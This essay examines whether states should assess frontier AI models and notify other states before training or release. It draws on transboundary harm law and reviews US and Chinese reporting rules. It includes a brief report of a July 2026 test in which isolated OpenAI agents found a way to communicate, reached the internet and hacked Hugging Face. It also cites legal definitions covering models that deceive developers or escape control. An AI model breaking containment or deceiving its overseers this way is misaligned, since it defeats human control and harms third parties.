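# International notification and impact assessment for frontier AI training and deployment

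## What prior notification and frontier AI mean

International notification and impact assessment for frontier AI is a proposed set of duties between states. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Before a company trains or releases such a model, its home state would have to study the harm the model could do in other countries and tell those countries about it. The idea comes from older law on dams, chemical works, nuclear reactors and other activities that are lawful but dangerous to neighbouring countries.

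Few proposals would apply that entire older procedure to AI. More often, notification is one clause in a wider treaty plan or one item in current diplomacy. Instead of a treaty, some proposals rely on market access rules, which are domestic laws that set conditions for offering a model in a territory, wherever its developer made it.

### The procedure for hazardous activities

The fullest general version of the procedure is in the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001). The Commission is the UN body of legal experts that codifies and develops international law. It took up the subject in 1978 because its existing work covered only wrongful acts, and a state can seriously damage its neighbours even when it acts lawfully and carefully. Sreenivasa Rao Pemmaraju, who took over the work in 1997, recounts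 in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2023) that the first expert in charge wanted rules that would "regulate without recourse to prohibition". The UN General Assembly took note of the articles but did not make them a treaty.

The articles apply to lawful activities that carry a risk of significant harm in another state through their "physical consequences". The next section discusses this limit, which matters a good deal for software. The Commission measured risk by the probability and size of harm together, so the articles cover both a high chance of significant harm and a small chance of disaster. "Significant" harm is more than detectable but need not be "serious". The test is objective, so a risk counts if a properly informed observer would have seen it, even if the people running the activity did not.

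Two states have roles in what follows. The state of origin is the one in whose territory, or under whose jurisdiction or control, the activity takes place. The affected state is one likely to suffer the harm. The steps run like this:

1. Authorisation (article 6). The state of origin must make the activity subject to its own prior permission. A major change to the activity also needs permission, as does any change that would turn a harmless activity into a risky one.
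2. Risk assessment (article 7). The state must base its decision on an assessment of the harm the activity could do across the border.
3. Notification (article 8). If the assessment points to a risk of significant harm, the state of origin must notify the affected state in good time, and send it the assessment and the technical information behind it. It then holds back its decision for up to six months while it waits for a reply. A pause of this kind is a standstill.
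4. Consultation (article 9). Either state can call for talks in good faith about preventive measures. If the talks fail, the state of origin may still go ahead, but it has to take the other state's interests into account.
5. Continuing exchange of information (article 12). While the activity runs, the states keep passing each other whatever bears on preventing harm.
6. Emergency notice (article 17). If there is an emergency, the state of origin must tell the affected state without delay and by the fastest means it has.

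Authorisation comes first in the list because a government that cannot withhold a permit has little to consult about. In practice, the government decides on the permit after the assessment, the notice and any talks.

All these duties fall on states, although the operator is often a private company. A government has to set up and apply a suitable regulatory framework, but the Commission did not expect it to run chemical plants itself. The underlying standard is due diligence, a state's duty to take reasonable measures to prevent harm from its territory, including harm by private actors. This duty concerns conduct, so harm alone does not prove a breach. The Commission's example is the pollution of the Rhine from the Sandoz chemical works in 1986, after which the Swiss government acknowledged that it had not regulated the industry adequately.

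### A power plant near a border

The Espoo Convention puts much the same steps into a binding treaty. States adopted it in Espoo, Finland, in 1991, and the current text is UNECE's *Convention on Environmental Impact Assessment in a Transboundary Context* (2017). UNECE is the UN Economic Commission for Europe, whose members also include the United States, Canada and the Central Asian states. The Convention has a list of hazardous activities, which runs from oil refineries to large pig farms. The International Law Commission decided against such a list, partly because new technology would soon make it outdated.

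Suppose country A plans a gas-fired power station ten kilometres upwind of its border with country B. The list includes thermal power stations with a heat output of 300 megawatts or more. If the plant is that big and is likely to do significant harm across the border, A has to notify B as early as possible, and no later than it informs its own public. The notice describes the plant, whatever A knows about its effects in B, and the kind of decision A is about to take. It also gives B a reasonable time to answer. If B declines to take part or does not answer in time, the rest of the procedure does not apply.

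If B joins in, the next step is the impact assessment, which documents the harm the plant could do and how its builders will prevent it. The assessment is made before the decision, and it must cover reasonable alternatives, including not building the plant, and identify gaps in knowledge. People in the part of B that the plant would affect can comment on it, with the same opportunities as people in A. The two governments then consult about ways to reduce the harm, on a timetable they agree at the start. A must take "due account" of all this when it decides, and must send B the decision with its reasons.

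The process continues after the decision. If either country learns something before construction begins that could have changed the outcome, it must tell the other at once, and either can ask for talks about revising the decision. Once the plant is running, the two can agree to monitor it and compare its effects with the predictions.

If A never sends a notice, B can ask for information. If the two then disagree about whether significant harm is likely, either can put the question to an inquiry commission of three experts, which normally has two months to give an advisory opinion.

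The two texts place notice and assessment in a different order, which matters for AI. Under the Commission's articles, the assessment comes first and the notice includes its findings. Under Espoo, the notice goes out before the assessment is finished so that the affected state can help shape it. A state could therefore send an Espoo-style notice about a model that does not exist yet, while a notice under the Commission's approach would require at least an assessment of the planned model.

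The Convention also covers major changes to existing activities, and states disagree about what counts as one. In a statement in nuclear-news' *Espoo Convention under pressure* (2026), environmental groups report that the Convention's review committee found France in breach over Tricastin 1, an old reactor whose operating life France wants to extend without first assessing the impact. They add that France intends to block a formal finding. This is the campaigners' account of an ongoing dispute. Deciding which changes count as major is also a problem for AI, because developers keep changing models after release.

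The magazine UN Today counts 45 parties to the Convention, and more than 1,000 cross-border cases under it and its sister protocol. Nearly all of the parties are in Europe, the Caucasus and Central Asia. In 2001 they adopted an amendment to let any UN member join. The official treaty record, the United Nations' *Amendment to the Convention on Environmental Impact Assessment in a Transboundary Context*, gives 26 August 2014 as the date the amendment entered into force and listed 40 parties to it in April 2026. But the parties may not consider an application from outside the region until the amendment is in force for all who were parties to the Convention on 27 February 2001. The United Kingdom and Armenia were both parties by then, and neither was on the April 2026 list, so the Council of the European Union has called on them to ratify before the parties' meeting of 1 to 4 December 2026. Until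 both do, countries outside the region, such as China, cannot join. The United States doesn't need the amendment because it belongs to UNECE, but it signed the Convention in 1991 and never ratified it.

### Notification, alerts and consent

Prior notification means telling other states, or an international body, about an activity before it starts or before the government authorises it. An incident alert comes after something has gone wrong. Lawyers and diplomats use the word "notification" for both. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, states concluded a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, which deals with incident alerts. The Rio Declaration of 1992, as Pemmaraju notes, calls for "prior and timely notification" of activities that may do significant environmental harm across borders. For AI, a government that warns others after thieves have copied a model is sending an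 incident alert. To give prior notification, it would have had to tell them while the company was still planning the model, or at least before the company put it to use.

Notification also does not require other states' permission. The International Law Commission gave affected states a right to engage with the state of origin over how to manage the risk, and said plainly that this is not a right to veto the project. The same holds under the Espoo Convention, as the International Association for Impact Assessment explains in a 2020 guide that shares the treaty's name, *Convention on Environmental Impact Assessment in a Transboundary Context*. A treaty could make a training run depend on other states' consent, but that would be a much stronger proposal, and calling it "notification" hides its main feature.

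### The life of a frontier model

This section and later ones use a hypothetical case, called the example model, to illustrate frontier AI. A private developer (the company or body that trains a model) builds it in one state and offers it worldwide. It has 200 billion active parameters. Parameters, or weights, are the adjustable numbers that training sets, and the active ones are those used to process a given piece of text. The model is trained on 30 trillion tokens, each a word or a fragment of one.

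The first stage is pre-training. The model predicts the next token in a vast body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights after each batch to make the predictions better. Engineers measure the work in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on a computer. A common rule of thumb is six FLOP per active parameter per token:

6 × (200 × 10⁹) × (30 × 10¹²) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

A training run of 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations would take about 52 days on 20,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Some proposals set a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which certain duties apply. Under these proposals, the first check would be whether the run exceeds the threshold.

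A pre-trained model can continue a text but does not yet work well as an assistant. In post-training, the developer trains it further on examples of good answers, ratings of its output, and tasks such as programming where a computer can check the result. This takes extra computation, which the sum above leaves out. Post-training can change what the model is able to do as well as how it responds. A developer can repeat post-training on the same pre-trained model several times and release a new version each time, so one large training run may lead to a series of products.

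During and after this stage, the developer runs evaluations, which test what the model can do or tends to do. It may also write a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

The first people to use a new model are usually the developer's own staff. Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, before or without release. Staff may have the model write code or run experiments, sometimes with wide access to the company's computers. Outsiders may not know that the model exists. A rule that applies only on release does not cover this period, or any model that the company never releases.

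Release through an online service comes next for most commercial models. Customers send requests to the developer's servers, and the weights stay there. The developer can watch for misuse, block requests, or withdraw the model. For the example model, release means that people in nearly every country get access at about the same time, so nearly every state is a possible affected state. The power plant had one neighbour downwind. (Espoo even leaves out impacts that are "exclusively of a global nature".)

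Some developers go further and publish the weights, which makes the model an open-weight model. Anyone can then download it, run it on their own machines and retrain it, including to remove its safeguards. The developer can take down its own copy but can't withdraw copies that others have downloaded.

A state could give notice before any of these stages, and what it could usefully put in the notice changes as the model develops.

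| Notice before | What the state of origin could report | What other states' comments could still affect |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Planned computation, data and security; forecasts of ability | Whether and how the run goes ahead |
| Post-training | Tests of the pre-trained model; planned methods | Which abilities the developer trains for, and with what safeguards |
| Internal deployment | Early evaluations; planned uses and access | What the model may touch; protection of the weights |
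| Online release | Fuller evaluations; a safety case | Safeguards, timing and places of release, with withdrawal still possible later |
| Publication of weights | The same, plus tests of how easily others can remove the safeguards | The decision to publish, but nothing once copies are out |

These stages can overlap or repeat. Developers test models partway through training, and a company may publish weights on the same day it opens the online service. A new round of post-training on a model already in public use also raises the same question as Tricastin, whether a change is big enough to restart the procedure.

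Almost any version of the scheme faces three objections. First, critics say that a procedure built for power stations, with months for replies and talks, is too slow for companies that release new models several times a year. Second, a notice detailed enough to be useful might give trade secrets or dangerous technical knowledge to competitors and hostile governments. Third, other states may have no way to tell whether a notice is true or whether there should have been one. B's inspectors can see a power station from across the river, but a training run looks from outside like any other work in a data centre.

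## Whether international law already requires states to assess and notify

No treaty obliges a government to tell other governments about an AI model before a company trains or releases it. But customary international law, which arises from what states generally do in the belief that the law requires it, binds every state even without a treaty. If custom already covers frontier AI, an affected state could demand an assessment of the example model today, and a treaty would mainly settle the details.

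There is a fairly good case that international law already requires states to assess the risk of frontier AI. The case that it also requires them to notify other states before training or release is weaker, and the lawyers discussed below who have applied this law to AI do not make it.

### From mined waters to a data centre

The argument begins with harm that private parties cause from a state's territory. In the *Trail Smelter* arbitration, the tribunal held that Canada must pay compensation for damage that fumes from a Canadian smelter had done in the United States. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) stated a broader rule in *Corfu Channel* in 1949, after British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, holding that a state may not knowingly let others use its territory for "acts contrary to the rights of other states". Coco and Dias (2024), in *‘Handle with Care’*, point out that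 private parties can commit these acts and that the rule applies even if the acts are not attributable to a government. So it makes no difference that the state of origin neither built nor owns the example model. The state is responsible for its own failure to supervise the company, not for the company's conduct.

The state must also have known of the danger, or been in a position where it should have known. Having no reporting law is a weak excuse for not knowing what developers are doing, because on Coco and Dias's account every state must acquire the minimum apparatus it needs to meet its duties. Beyond that minimum, a state must do what is reasonable given its capacity, and take more care as the possible harm grows. A state that hosts a frontier developer usually has a lot of capacity because it can license, inspect and prosecute the company, which an affected state cannot do.

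Reasonable measures include assessing the risk. In *Pulp Mills* (2010), a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over factories on their border river, the ICJ treated an environmental impact assessment as part of the diligence a state owes its neighbour.

Notification is the last step in a sequence that the ICJ set out in 2015, when it decided two linked disputes between Costa Rica and Nicaragua, one of them over a road that Costa Rica had built along the border. A state must first check whether a planned activity risks significant environmental harm across the border. If it does, the state must carry out an impact assessment. If the assessment confirms the risk, the state must notify and consult the affected state where that is necessary to work out preventive measures. The Court drew this sequence from customary international law, and it is close to the one in the International Law Commission's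 articles. The Court found Costa Rica in breach for building the road without an assessment, although Nicaragua had not proved significant harm. But it did not apply the duty to notify, because without an assessment there was no finding of risk to trigger that duty.

That is an awkward precedent for AI because the duty to notify depends on the state of origin's own assessment. If that state concludes that the example model poses no significant risk to other states, it does not have to notify them, and they may never learn that the risk was in question.

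Some international lawyers state the duty more confidently. Dasgupta and Gupta (2025), in *Duty to Notify an Impending Disaster on Earth and in Outer Space*, describe an emerging norm that a state must warn others of a coming disaster even if it merely happens to know about it. They treat the state of origin's own duty to notify as well established, citing *Corfu Channel* and *Pulp Mills*. Both cases are less useful for AI than they look. In *Pulp Mills*, Argentina and Uruguay had a treaty on the river with its own notification procedure. In *Corfu Channel*, Albania had to warn ships of mines that were already in the water, so the case is good authority for requiring an incident alert but much weaker authority for requiring a state to announce a training run six months ahead.

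### What lawyers have derived for AI

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) apply the precautionary principle to the possibility that AI could cause human extinction, accepting that scientists disagree about whether the threat is real. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration's version of the principle, where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. They argue that this is now a general principle of international law and that the alarm among AI experts is enough to trigger it.

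Under the precautionary principle, states should not wait to act, but the principle doesn't specify exactly what they owe or to whom. Druzin and colleagues therefore turn to the right to life in human rights law. States have to protect life against private companies as well as against their own officials. The threat need not be imminent. In *Daniel Billy v. Australia*, the UN Human Rights Committee considered deaths that rising seas might cause 10 to 15 years later. The victims also need not live in the state concerned, since the Inter-American Court of Human Rights has said that states can be responsible for harm to people abroad from activities on their territory. Druzin and colleagues derive the content of the duty mainly from European cases about dangerous activities, such as a waste site or a reservoir close to people's homes. In their reading, states must continually assess the risks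 and regulate the licensing, operation, security and supervision of the activity.

That amounts to a permit system with an assessment attached, but no notice to other states. The article's closest precedent for such notice is *MOX Plant*, a 2001 order in which the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea told Ireland and the United Kingdom to exchange information about the risks of a British nuclear fuel plant. Druzin and colleagues take from it a general duty to cooperate. But Ireland already knew about the plant and was suing over it, so the order offers little guidance on what is owed to a state that doesn't know a project exists. They also cite *Tătar v. Romania*, in which the European Court of Human Rights faulted Romania for failing to evaluate industrial risks and inform the public, but Romania owed that information to residents rather than to a foreign government.

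A practical advantage of the human rights route is that courts and committees can already hear complaints. An affected state that relied on precaution alone might find no tribunal with jurisdiction.

Coco and Dias go further on assessment. They wrote their chapter in 2021 for a handbook on warfare and AI, so their examples are mostly weapons, disinformation and facial recognition. Besides *Corfu Channel*, they rely on the no-harm principle, the customary duty behind the Commission's articles. In their view, a diligent state should ensure that any AI system it develops, buys, sells or uses goes through impact assessment from conception to deployment. Impartial experts should carry out the assessment, consult academics and civil society, and look for harm that third parties could foreseeably cause with the system. Parties to the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions already have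 a similar duty to review whether a new weapon would be lawful, and Coco and Dias would have them repeat the review periodically for weapons that keep learning.

They say that governments should exchange the results of their legal reviews and their research into AI's effects. That is useful, but it falls well short of prior notification, because it sets no deadline for sharing the information and gives the recipient no set period to reply.

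The same reasoning has since been applied to AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks by themselves. *Governing AI Agents Globally*, a Just Security article by staff of the Partnership on AI, a body that works on AI policy with companies and civil society, says that international law "arguably" obliges states to take care when they allow agents to be developed and deployed on their territory. The duty would cover both malfunction and misuse, and would protect foreign states, companies and individuals. The article is based on a Partnership on AI policy brief, *AI Agents & Global Governance*, whose summary is less hedged and lists preventing cross-border harm among the things governments must do. The article's recommendations include testing before and after deployment, systems to detect failures, and human oversight of high-stakes decisions, but not notifying other states.

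Luo (2026) applies due diligence to companies that supply computing power, as a way to deal with hostile operations that fall short of the use of force. A state could, for example, require these companies to identify customers, keep records and report defined kinds of high-risk activity. These measures could give the government information to include in a notice to other states, but they wouldn't oblige it to send one.

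### Harm without a physical cause

The International Law Commission limited its 2001 articles to "physical consequences" without language models in mind. It wanted to keep the subject manageable, and in particular to leave out the effects of one country's monetary or economic policy on another.

If the example model helps someone make a pathogen, the victims suffer physical harm, but it was text that crossed the border. If the model runs as an agent, breaks into a power company's network and cuts off a city's electricity, the result is again physical and the cause is a stream of data. A generous reading of the articles could cover both cases. Large-scale fraud or false news during an election would be much harder to fit, because the losses are of money and trust.

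Coco and Dias reply that the limit is in the Commission's draft, not in the underlying customary law. They cite an earlier expert in charge of the subject, who wrote in 1983 that nobody had meant to confine it to ecological questions. But the expert assumed in the same sentence that the subject was "physical uses of territory", so the citation supports their argument less than they suggest. They also list cases in which states or judges have recognised non-physical losses, such as lost revenue, anxiety about possible nuclear damage and the cost of moving a population. However, anxiety and relocation are reactions to a physical hazard.

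The better examples of state duties about harm that travels by signal come from treaties. A 1936 convention required its parties to prevent broadcasts from their territory that incited war or harmed international understanding through false statements. The constitution of the International Telecommunication Union requires states to try to prevent electrical installations from disrupting telecommunications in other countries. That states signed treaties to create these duties may suggest that they did not think customary international law already covered the matter.

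The *Corfu Channel* rule fits AI better than the other legal bases because it is not limited to physical effects and can cover fraud and sabotage by software. But it gives the least guidance on assessment and notice, and lists no steps for states to follow. Those steps are in the articles and the environmental judgments.

### Borrowing from environmental law

The case law has a similar gap. The two judgments that turn due diligence into a duty to assess, *Pulp Mills* and the 2015 decision, were about rivers, and both use the term *environmental* impact assessment. The more general duty not to harm other states is older than environmental law, as Coco and Dias say. Early disputes concerned weapons, the treatment of foreigners and hostile propaganda, and *Corfu Channel* was about mines. Finland, France and the Netherlands have all referred to due diligence in stating how international law applies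 to computer networks. A court could extend the two judgments to AI by analogy, but that would be a new application of the law, and a state of origin could fairly say that it had never agreed to it.

National practice does not yet supply a common rule either. Oweke's *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?* contrasts Singapore's voluntary frameworks and India's non-binding guidelines with a Brazilian bill still pending in the Chamber of Deputies and an American plan for future federal legislation. Customary international law requires a general practice that states regard as legally required, and these countries do not even share the same kind of domestic policy. The Just Security article also relies on the UN's norms for state behaviour online, which it describes as voluntary.

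The precautionary principle is also contested, as Druzin and colleagues acknowledge. A World Trade Organization panel found in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a principle of general or customary law. Arie Trouwborst, whom they also cite, confines it to the environment. They attribute a weaker reading to the jurist James Crawford, under which precaution permits a state to regulate under uncertainty but does not require it to. On that reading, the principle would protect a government that restricted the example model, for instance against a trade complaint, but would not oblige any government to restrict it.

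Due diligence can often be enough, however, without the precautionary principle. In 2011 the seabed chamber of the law of the sea tribunal held that due diligence already requires action where the evidence is incomplete but there are "plausible indications of potential risks". The Commission's articles also cover a small chance of disaster. An affected state could rely on the ruling and the articles without asking a court to settle the status of the precautionary principle, at least for dangers such as cyberattacks, for which some evidence exists. The argument is harder to make for extinction, where Druzin and colleagues probably do need the principle.

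They would like to go further and put the burden of proof on developers, who know most about their own models. The ICJ refused to shift the burden in *Pulp Mills*. If it did the same in a case about AI, an affected state would have to produce evidence about a model it had never seen and that the developer might not have finished training.

Critics also dispute whether precaution makes sense for AI. The legal scholar John McGinnis, whom Druzin and colleagues quote, argues that AI's benefits are certain while there is no consensus on its risk, and would postpone regulation until governments know more. He draws on Cass Sunstein's criticism of the precautionary principle. Druzin and colleagues answer that Sunstein himself makes an exception for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. This is a fair answer for the most extreme risks, but McGinnis's objection still has force for ordinary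 ones. His objection applies more to restrictions on AI than to an assessment, which is far less burdensome and would give governments some of the knowledge he wants them to wait for.

### Unpredictable models and other people's choices

A state is usually responsible only for harm it could foresee, and the Just Security article concedes that an agent's behaviour may be too unpredictable for that. But Coco and Dias argue that a government already has warning if it allows AI systems to be used in situations they were not trained for, because researchers have documented that they fail in such situations. They give the hypothetical example of companies in one state using facial recognition on ethnic groups in another, with software that was never trained to recognise those groups.

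That example works because the failure is specific, whereas the general statement that AI is unpredictable is much vaguer. If that statement made every later harm foreseeable, any state that hosted a developer would be responsible for whatever harm followed. It may still be enough for a duty to assess, since a government can order tests without first knowing how a model could do harm. The objection is strongest later, when a court has to decide whether the state should pay compensation.

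American negligence law has a version of the same dispute. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article about injuries that autonomous agents cause, argues that developers should not escape liability merely because the injury came about in a new or obscure way. The article concerns lawsuits between private parties, so it is only a parallel. But a government that could see what kind of harm was likely would be in much the same position as such a developer.

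*Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence*, a paper on software that responds to attacks without waiting for a person, raises a different objection. It treats due diligence, like the attribution of an attack to a state, as dependent on "identifiable human intent". This seems right for attribution but doubtful for diligence, because the test under the *Corfu Channel* rule is whether people in government took reasonable care. As Druzin and colleagues note, the European Court of Human Rights has applied the duty to protect life to a natural disaster, which involved no intent.

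A more serious problem is that the harm may depend on other people's choices. When the Sandoz works polluted the Rhine, the river carried the chemicals into the next country without anyone else's involvement. The example model may do harm only because a criminal in a second state decides to use it against a victim in a third. Coco and Dias would have the assessment cover foreseeable misuse, which seems reasonable because developers already know a good deal about how people abuse their products. It is less clear that the harm comes from the state of origin's territory. If the criminal uses an online service that runs on servers there, part of the act takes place there and the government can order the company to stop it. If the criminal has downloaded the weights, nothing more need happen in the state of origin after publication. In that case, the argument from custom is strongest before publication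 and much weaker afterwards.

Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, gives a less dramatic case in which a firm in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on an open American model, and the chatbot gives patients false information. The firm's own liability may be fairly clear, but the liability of the American company that developed the model is unsettled. Tran looks to nuclear power for ways to avoid such questions. Under the Paris Convention on nuclear liability, the reactor operator pays for an accident whether or not anyone proves fault. The operator's insurance provides at least €700 million, the state then adds €500 million, and the member states together add €300 million. Tran says this would be difficult to copy because a reactor has one operator, while an AI product may have a long chain of developers, some of them small firms that could never pay.

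Tran's paper is about compensation and derives no duty to assess or notify beforehand. The two subjects overlap on whether a state can breach its obligations before harm occurs. Coco and Dias hold that a state breaches the *Corfu Channel* and no-harm principles only once harm has happened. If they are right, a government that says nothing about a dangerous model breaches neither principle if no harm follows. The 2015 road judgment is evidence against this view for assessment, since Costa Rica lost on that point without proof of significant harm. There is no equivalent ruling under customary law for notification.

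### The geoengineering parallel

Solar geoengineering gives some idea of how far customary international law can extend. In one version, aircraft would keep spraying particles into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet. No treaty specifically addresses it, and one state could do it alone. It might also disrupt the monsoon in countries that had no part in the decision.

Sulyok (2025), in *Can International Law Limit Our Technological Imagination?*, sets out three readings of the customary duty to prevent harm. The strictest bars a state from deploying a technology unless it can rule out significant cross-border harm. The middle reading allows deployment if the state meets certain safeguards. The International Law Commission's non-binding 2021 guidelines on the atmosphere take this approach, calling for caution, full disclosure and an environmental impact assessment. The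 weakest reading requires the state only to take steps to limit side effects. Sulyok rejects it because it would reduce the duty to prevent harm to little more than a duty to repair it.

Even the weakest of the three readings includes a prior impact assessment, which is good evidence that assessment is the most firmly established part of the custom. A duty to notify particular states is not a defining part of any of them, and the closest equivalent is the guidelines' call for disclosure.

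The duty of prevention is also easier to apply to geoengineering than to AI, because the harm would be physical and environmental, and researchers can use climate models to predict, to some extent, which regions would suffer. Three-quarters of the states that took part in the ICJ's climate proceedings argued that the duty applies to climate change. Yet in an article published in May 2025, Sulyok reported finding no judgment that a state had breached the preventive side of the duty before any material harm occurred. The road case is an exception only for the narrower duty to assess. Lawyers had also not settled whether research requires as much care as deployment. For AI, the answer to the same question would determine whether the duty begins before training or only before release.

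If customary law is this uncertain about particles in the stratosphere, it is unlikely to be clearer about a language model. Governments could change that by saying openly that they regard assessment and notice as legally required for AI, and then acting on it, but scholarly articles cannot.

Sulyok's point about treaties matters to drafters because states can replace customary law among themselves but cannot sign away the rights of countries that have not consented. If the United States and China agreed to notify only each other about new models, Brazil or Kenya would keep any customary right it already had to an assessment of the risks to its own people.

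## How a government learns what its developers are doing

Costa Rica's government knew about its border road from the start because it built the road. A government that hosts a frontier developer usually depends on a private company to tell it about training runs. It can't notify other states of a run it doesn't know about, though ignorance may be a poor legal excuse.

Information about the example model would have to pass through several people and agencies before it reached a foreign government, and it could stop at any step. The developer's staff plan the training run and test the model, and its lawyers decide whether any law requires a report. If one does, a public agency receives the report and either files it or passes it to the officials who judge risks to other countries. Those officials then need both legal permission and a reason to share it with foreign governments.

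The United States, home to most of the leading developers, has an additional weakness because its main binding reporting laws come from California and New York, while international law treats the whole country as the state of origin. A California state office could therefore hold a report that nobody in the State Department has seen.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting the original run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (training that rewards good results). The heavier duties apply to large frontier developers, whose corporate group had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

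A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control.

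The developer must also publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new model, summarising its risk assessments and their results. Foreign officials can read the report on the company's website, but they may get no warning before the release because the company can publish the report that same day.

Large developers also send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal deployment. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. A developer could therefore use a model internally for weeks before the office receives anything about it.

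Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The definition of an incident is narrow. The theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, so California might not be told about a theft even though other governments would want an alert about it more than about any other incident.

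*New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) describes a recent case that is harder to classify. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of a group of agents, most of them copies of an unreleased research model. The agents were supposed to stay isolated from one another, but they found a way to communicate, got onto the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Unless the attack caused harm on the scale given in the definition of catastrophic risk, OpenAI would have to report it only if the models had deceived the company to get around its controls and this deception had materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI's lawyers could have argued that the attack met these conditions or that it didn't.

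New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 and a heavily amended version in March 2026, which Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes as closely tracking California's law. The two laws have the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and the same revenue test, but their reporting rules differ. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and requires them to get the state's agreement if they want a different schedule for their internal-use summaries.

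Large developers must also register. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, requires a disclosure statement with the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. It does not require a list of models, so the register will not show what the developers are training. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (Public.Law, 2026) lets the office in charge add reporting requirements by regulation, which is probably the quickest way for any American authority to start collecting notices of training runs. However, the office has very little staff, and its first full-time hire came in September, according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). A third law, Illinois's SB 315, takes effect in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*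 (2026).

Federal law could still override all of these state laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", as DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports. An executive order cannot override a state law by itself; only Congress or a court can. A draft bill in June 2026 would have suspended state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), but Congress did not pass it. New York has since opened its register, and on 17 November its attorney general announced a unit to enforce the act.

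### Promises to the White House

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required the Commerce Department to make companies report planned and current training runs above 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had finished its rule on quarterly reports.

Voluntary agreements have partly filled the gap. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the Commerce Department's US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), access to major new models before and after release. These agreements are the closest the United States has to a channel for informing other governments, because the institute planned from the start to work with its British counterpart, and in late 2024 the two jointly tested a Claude model and OpenAI's o1. But access requires the company's consent and begins only once there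 is a model to test, long after the company has decided to train it.

The newest promise is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company monitors its models during training and deployment. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and so does an outside auditor. A committee of independent directors receives the reports and makes sure problems are fixed.

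All of that information goes to the company's own board. The accord created no regulatory requirements, and Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes it as in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation but says that other questions remain open. Self-regulation may well make models safer, but even if it worked perfectly, it would give the government no information to put in a notice to Brazil or Kenya.

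Two weeks before the signing, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other campaign groups complained more broadly in a letter to Senate leaders that neither lawmakers nor the public had meaningful insight into what the models can do. They wrote that voluntary transparency would "reach only as far as tech companies will allow".

The White House may know more than the accord implies. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, say that a bill requiring federal approval before each release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. They also report that a White House task force has given developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. An administration with that much informal influence can probably find out about a model before the public does. But an affected state can't rely on a practice that the next president could drop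 without changing any law.

### China's filing and incident rules

China's rules are national and binding, so they avoid the American problem of reports reaching only one state's government. These rules cover a different stage from the American ones and mostly address a different danger.

In 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China (the internet regulator) and six other bodies issued interim measures that require some providers of generative AI to carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithm. The requirement applies to public services that could influence opinion or mobilise people. General rules on algorithms from 2022 let providers file up to ten working days after a service starts, but in practice regulators expect chatbot providers to register before launch. There is no compute threshold, so a model's size does not determine whether it needs a filing. A 2024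 technical document for these assessments lists 31 risks, mostly about content, such as subversion, discrimination and infringement of other people's rights.

The measures do not apply to a company that develops or uses generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. They therefore do not cover training, internal deployment, or services that a Chinese company offers only to foreigners, though other states have the most reason to ask about those services.

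Separate cybersecurity rules, in force since November 2025, require operators of critical infrastructure to report a serious incident within one hour and most other network operators to do so within four. These deadlines are much shorter than California's or New York's. But the rules concern damage to networks and data, so they might cover the theft of a model's weights, but not a model that helps someone abroad make a pathogen.

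| Source of information | What it covers | What the developer provides, and when | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties need revenue over $500 million | Risk summary by release; internal-use summary about every 3 months; incidents in 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at risk | The public; Office of Emergency Services |
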